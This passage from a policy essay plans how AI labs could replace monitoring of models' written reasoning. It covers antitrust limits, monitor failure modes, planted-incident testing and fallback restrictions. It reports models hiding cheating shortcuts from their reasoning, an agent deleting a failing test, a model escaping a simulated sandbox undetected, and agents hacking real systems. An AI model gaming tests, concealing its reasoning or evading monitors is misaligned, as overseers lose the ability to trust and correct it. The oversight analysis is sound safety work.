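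The political response to the request for an antitrust exemption has been poor. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption, because the combination could shield them from new competitors (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Law360 ran the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

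Labs may not need an antitrust exemption to change a safety practice together. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One thought a standard-setting organisation might be enough, while another warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Both could be right, but a standards body that any developer can join, and that keeps prices and release dates out of its discussions, would be harder to misuse than private talks among the largest labs.

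An American exemption would not protect the labs in Europe. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), so companies have to assess for themselves whether their agreements are lawful. The Commission has written a specific safe harbour for sustainability standards but none for AI safety. However, its 2023 guidelines treat technical standards in general as normally lawful if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and access is on fair terms. A shared monitoring test could meet those conditions, but a binding date for dropping the old test might not. The EU's antitrust chief sees competition between AI companies as a way to reduce risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

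### How the transitions failed

The old protocol sometimes stays forever because adopting the new one does not allow anyone to stop using the old one. This *endless coexistence* is tolerable for IPv4 but more worrying for MCP's old handshake, which a malicious server can choose to avoid newer rules. Stopgaps make endless coexistence more likely. Thaler recalls that the Internet Architecture Board once recommended that certain workarounds for network address translation include an exit strategy, but a different body had to decide whether to enforce this. Whoever approves a temporary measure should also name the person who will end it.

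*Exceptions* can outlast the reason for granting them. On the ARPANET, nearly all exceptions had published end dates, but the payment card industry set none for its old terminals, and some SHA-1 certificates lasted a decade after new ones were banned. An exception without an end date in practice keeps a second, weaker protocol in use, and its users have little reason to switch.

*Unseen users*, those missing from the figures, are hard to deal with because they are seldom typical. Examples are the resolvers that sent no signals and the MCP servers that required a login. It is safer to count such users as unprepared until someone has checked.

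Sometimes people respond to trouble by switching the safeguard off, as Coqui-NET seems to have done with DNS validation. Firefox's button for restoring old versions of TLS made this easy for individuals. Planners who push hard against endless coexistence and exceptions make this failure more likely, because users who are not ready and cannot get more time will look for a way around the safeguard. Temporary, recorded exceptions are usually better than secret ones.

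A *flawed replacement* often has the same fault as the old protocol because the two share a feature. SWE-bench Pro still relies on tests from real projects, and some LIBOR successors still rely on thin markets. A new monitor could also miss what the old one missed if it is built on the same model or trained on the old monitor's past judgements.

The last failure is a *weakening presented as an upgrade*. Anthropic openly explained that it was dropping its promise to pause, but it called the new policy version 3.0, and people reasonably expect a higher version number to mean a better product. The new version also improved reporting, which made the loss harder to judge. The simplest precaution is to publish a list of everything the old protocol prohibited or required that the new one does not. For version 3.0, the first item on that list would have been the ban on proceeding without adequate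 safeguards.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

When a network change fails, connections break and users complain. Those whose hosts lost access in 1983 knew the same day. A failed safety change may produce no sign, because a monitor that misses a dangerous action looks the same from outside as one with nothing to find.

Suppose a lab's agents take ten dangerous actions a month, and the old monitor catches nine of them. The lab installs a new monitor that catches only six. Alerts fall by a third, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the agents. The lab then releases a new model that takes 15 dangerous actions a month, and the new monitor catches nine. Alerts are back to nine a month, but missed actions have risen from one to six.

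The lab could detect this by planting actions it knows to be dangerous and counting how many the monitor catches. The result is only as good as the planted cases, and staff may not think of the methods a capable model would use. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, a problem network engineers did not face when checking whether a host supported TCP.

AI models also change during the transition, so before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Engineers could compare resolvers fairly directly before and after the DNS root key changed because a resolver's job stayed essentially the same. Suppose the old monitor catches 90 of 100 planted actions by a lab's current model but only 60 by the next model, while a new monitor catches 85 and 80. If the lab compares the old monitor on the current model with the new monitor on the next model, it sees 90 against 80 and might keep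 the old monitor. But on the model it is about to release, the new monitor catches 20 more actions. The lab has to test both monitors on both models to find this out.

The lab also has to repeat its comparison of the old monitor and the replacement. Anthropic published system cards for four models between April and September 2026, so a year's notice, like MCP's, could span several generations of models. The old monitor might be adequate when the notice period begins and useless before it ends, even if nobody has changed it. A replacement that passed its tests at the start could also become useless before the lab finished installing it.

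## A worked plan for replacing the monitoring of models' written reasoning

The monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may be the first that labs have to replace. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), warned that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, quotes this passage.

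### How the monitoring works and who depends on it

The monitor is usually a second model that reads an agent's notes to itself along with the agent's instructions and actions. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a program that fails a test, and it deletes the test. The deletion might look like tidying up, but the notes may show that the agent couldn't fix the program and deleted the test to make the failure disappear. The monitor can then block the change or alert a person.

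Only some monitors act in time to prevent harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), describes monitors that block an agent's actions before they cause harm. According to Blockchain News, the system OpenAI described in March for its internal agents covered more than 99.9 per cent of traffic but reviewed sessions up to 30 minutes after they ended.

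*Loss of Oversight*, an earlier AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. Written reasoning helps with all three. OpenAI monitors all the tool-using work that outside customers do with Astra, at what it calls "significant compute cost". It regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. But OpenAI's evidence that Astra is aligned comes partly from reading Astra's reasoning, as *Astra is hard to monitor* points out. If that reasoning becomes less informative, both the monitoring and the evidence of alignment get weaker.

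Public institutes and outside investigators also depend on this monitoring. When AISI tested Anthropic's models, it compared their reasoning with their outputs and found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce misleading outputs. After AI agents hacked systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face and other companies, outside investigators were "heavily reliant" on the agents' written reasoning, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators.

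### Signs that it is weakening

Reading a model's written reasoning is most useful when the model needs to write it out and does so candidly. AISI's December findings cast doubt on both conditions. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best of the models tested earlier managed only 6-minute problems. AISI had cautioned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, so the real improvement may be smaller.

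Models have also become better at following instructions about what to write in their reasoning, which suggests they could leave out things a monitor needs to see. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found this ability reassuringly weak. By September, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of medium-length passages, compared with 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

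In these tests, researchers told the models what to do, and AISI has no figures for how often models control their reasoning this way in ordinary use. Such control is still hard to sustain when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI says that the monitors the company uses, which check actions as well as reasoning, remain reliable. AISI also considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

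A lab's own training can also damage the method. Google analysed a small run, separate from its released models, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with cheating became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning over the run, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of such shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

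If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track how many the model took, there were about 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while the number it left out rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the mentions would have seen a modest improvement. Labs therefore have good reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

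### The case for preserving it

Korbak says this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now". That is a strong reason to keep it working for as long as possible, and labs control some of the causes of its decline. In its November experiments, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling their reasoning, and that some designs let models do more reasoning without writing it down. Astra uses one such design, recurrent depth, in which the model processes the same text several times. OpenAI believes this has had little effect so far.

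Labs could agree on how far such changes may go. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, wants "shared bounds for monitorability" so that no lab gains by letting its models become harder to read. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment, but it has not named the limit, so nobody can check whether it has kept the promise. Regulators may already have some of the necessary figures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice has developers send the AI Office the kind of monitorability results that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked them to publish.

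Legal scholars have also argued, as Winter (2026) does in *Suspicious Minds*, that advances in AI must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. But OpenAI attributes most of Astra's decline to its greater ability. If that is right, preserving the method could eventually mean giving up some of that ability, and a lab that did so alone would fall behind.

Labs should therefore protect the monitoring of models' written reasoning while they prepare to replace it. They must start preparing before the old monitor fails, because they need a working monitor to compare the replacement against.

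### Possible replacements

A monitor that sees only an agent's actions is the simplest alternative, but the evidence on it is mixed. It did well in OpenAI's tests of Astra. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, however, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards turned off and still refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. Such a monitor also has trouble judging motives, for example whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

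Activation probes, which read the numbers inside the network, do not depend on what the model writes. In September OpenAI was still investigating such methods as alternatives to reading the reasoning. Running probes requires access to the model's internals, which would exclude most outside investigators, and engineers generally have to rebuild the probes for each new model. AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

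Tighter permissions avoid some of these problems because they work even if no one understands the model. An agent with no access to the payroll system cannot alter salaries, whatever it intends, but it also cannot help with payroll.

### A plan for six labs

Suppose six labs each run 100,000 agent sessions a day and use a monitor that reads both the models' written reasoning and their actions. They choose to replace it with a combination of an action monitor, activation probes and tighter permissions. They never give the new monitor the written reasoning, so that the trial can test whether it works without that information.

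The plan has to be fast because *Astra is hard to monitor* predicted in September 2026 that, if growing ability is the only cause of the decline, the method was unlikely to last another year without active improvement. The labs therefore set an end date of 30 September 2027.

| Phase | Dates in 2027 | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | January | An auditor has confirmed each lab's list of dependents |
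| Pilot at three labs | February and March | On each lab's newest model, the new monitor catches at least as many planted incidents as the old one |
| Parallel running at all six | April to June | The new monitor probably misses less than 1 per cent of serious incidents, and staff can handle its false alarms |
| Deprecation | July to September | Every dependent has moved or has an exception with an end date |
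| End of reliance | 30 September | – |

Three labs go first because a founding group of three was enough to bring in the others in the earlier six-lab example.

**Inventory.** Each lab lists every decision that uses written reasoning, including live alerts, release decisions, safety cases and incident investigations, and names what will replace it in each. Some uses may need additional data. For example, a record of an agent's actions may not explain to an investigator why it acted, so the labs might save the activations from suspicious sessions for later study. They should also test how much control every model still in use has over its reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not yet exist.

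From 30 September, no lab may count written reasoning as evidence that a model is safe enough to release or to have certain permissions. Staff and monitors may still read it, and labs should still avoid penalising it in training, because it could keep revealing problems for years. A lab that has met the conditions of the earlier phases can get up to 90 more days if its old monitor still passes a monthly test on its newest model. If the new monitor is not ready by the final date, the lab restricts its agents instead of moving the date again.

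**Emergency route.** In the monthly test, an auditor plants 100 incidents, and the old monitor fails if it catches fewer than 90. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of incidents on average would fail about 1 per cent of the time, and one that catches 80 per cent would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. A lab whose monitor fails tells the other labs within a day. It can switch to the new monitor early if that monitor does better on the same model, but the lab's agents stay restricted until the new monitor meets the 1 per cent standard, because a monitor can do better than a failed one and still not be good enough for full use.

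If the new monitor fails, a lab can return to monitoring written reasoning only for models whose reasoning is still informative. Each lab therefore stays ready to run its most recent model that passed the monthly test. Customers might have to use a less capable model for a while, but the lab could monitor it.

AISI is a good candidate to run this plan because it already measures monitorability and has offered to develop best practice with labs. But it depends on their cooperation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports in September that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, though it later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. AISI also had too little time to finish its tests of Astra. The labs should therefore sign contracts in January that guarantee AISI access and a minimum testing period, and a lab that withholds a model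 should not be able to move to the next phase with it.

AISI would design the tests and combine the results, and auditors inside each lab would check them. To reduce the antitrust risk, the labs would agree only on tests and definitions, and each would write the restrictions on its agents into its own policy.

### How long to run both monitors

If the new monitor missed 1 per cent of serious incidents, the chance that it would catch 300 independent incidents in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. A perfect record over 300 incidents therefore gives about 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. If one in every 100,000 sessions involves a serious incident, each lab would have about one a day.

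| Incidents, with no misses | Miss rate is probably below | Sessions needed | Time for six labs together | Time for one lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 million | 5 days | 30 days |
| 300 | 1% | 30 million | 50 days | 300 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 million | 500 days | More than 8 years |

If the monitor misses one incident, the labs need about 473 incidents in all to show the same thing, which would take 79 days and still fit between April and June. With two misses, the test would run past the end of June. A monitor that only just met the 1 per cent standard would still miss about 22 of the roughly 2,190 serious incidents the six labs would have each year, which is one reason to combine the monitor with tighter permissions.

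Combined figures can hide a lab whose monitor works badly. Each lab would contribute about 50 of the 300 incidents, and a perfect record over 50 shows only that the lab's miss rate is probably below 5.8 per cent. If both monitors miss an incident and nobody else notices it, the labs cannot count it, and the new monitor's record still looks perfect. Checking sessions at random would hardly help, because 10,000 sessions would contain an average of 0.1 serious incidents. Access logs and customer complaints are more likely to reveal what both monitors missed.

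False alarms matter too. If the new monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of sessions, each lab gets 1,000 false alarms a day for every real incident, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously. At 0.1 per cent there would be 100, which two people could review in a day if they spent ten minutes on each alarm.

#### Planted incidents

The labs can get evidence much faster by planting incidents in a copy of the real system, where the incidents can do no harm. A lab that plants ten a day has 300 in a month instead of in 300 days, and it knows about every one, including those that both monitors miss. It can also plant kinds of incident that have not happened yet.

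The 300 cases have to differ from one another. If they are variations on 30 designs, and the monitor responds the same way to every variation of a design, the lab effectively has 30 cases and can show only that the miss rate is below 9.5 per cent.

Planted incidents are weaker evidence if the model suspects a test. In one AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. At that rate, only 12 of 300 planted incidents would come from runs without such suspicion. Catching all 12 would show only that the miss rate is probably below 22 per cent. Counting only those 12 is pessimistic, since a model may suspect a test and still act as it normally would. But even 12 may be too many, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

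Each lab can partly get around this by replaying records of real incidents through the new monitor. The agents in those records were doing real work, so their situation looked less like a test. But the records come from older models and include only incidents that somebody discovered. The labs should therefore require the monitor to perform well on all three sources: 300 natural incidents across the group, 300 planted ones at each lab on its newest model, and every usable record of a past incident.

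### If the old monitor fails first

The new monitor may not be ready when the old one stops working. Suppose that 2 per cent of a lab's sessions are high-stakes, because the agent can change important systems or take irreversible actions, and that a person needs six minutes to review a session.

| Response | Daily cost to one lab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict agents to low-stakes work | 2,000 sessions, probably among the most valuable | The lab may have misjudged which work is low-stakes |
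| Have people review high-stakes sessions | 200 hours of work, or 25 reviewers | Reviewers cannot rely on the model's reasoning either |
| Have people review every session | 10,000 hours, or 1,250 reviewers | The same, and tired reviewers may approve almost anything |
| Pause all agents | All 100,000 sessions | The lab has a strong motive to deny that the monitor has failed |

Restriction should be the default. It takes effect immediately, does not require anyone to understand the model's motives, and leaves 98 per cent of sessions running. The remaining agents would still have an action monitor, and anything it missed would probably do less harm because their work is low-stakes. A lab could keep a short list of high-stakes tasks that it cannot stop, such as repairing a security hole, and have a person approve each action in those tasks before the agent takes it.

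A pause gives the most protection, and some at OpenAI think the industry may need to slow down anyway. The Stack quotes Pachocki as saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But a pause would also stop agents that do safety research or defend against attacks. And if one failed test meant shutting down every agent, a lab would be tempted to make the test easier.

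Pausing one dangerous activity is easier to accept. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk evaluations. AISI then tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and redesigned its tests, and by 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During the pause it presumably learned less about what new models could do in cyberattacks.

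If the lab cannot enforce the restrictions, or the model causes a serious incident despite them, the lab should pause the model completely. It should also limit how long the restrictions can last, because staff will gradually find reasons to add exceptions. If the new monitor has not met the standard after 90 days, the lab withdraws the model and goes back to the last one it could monitor.
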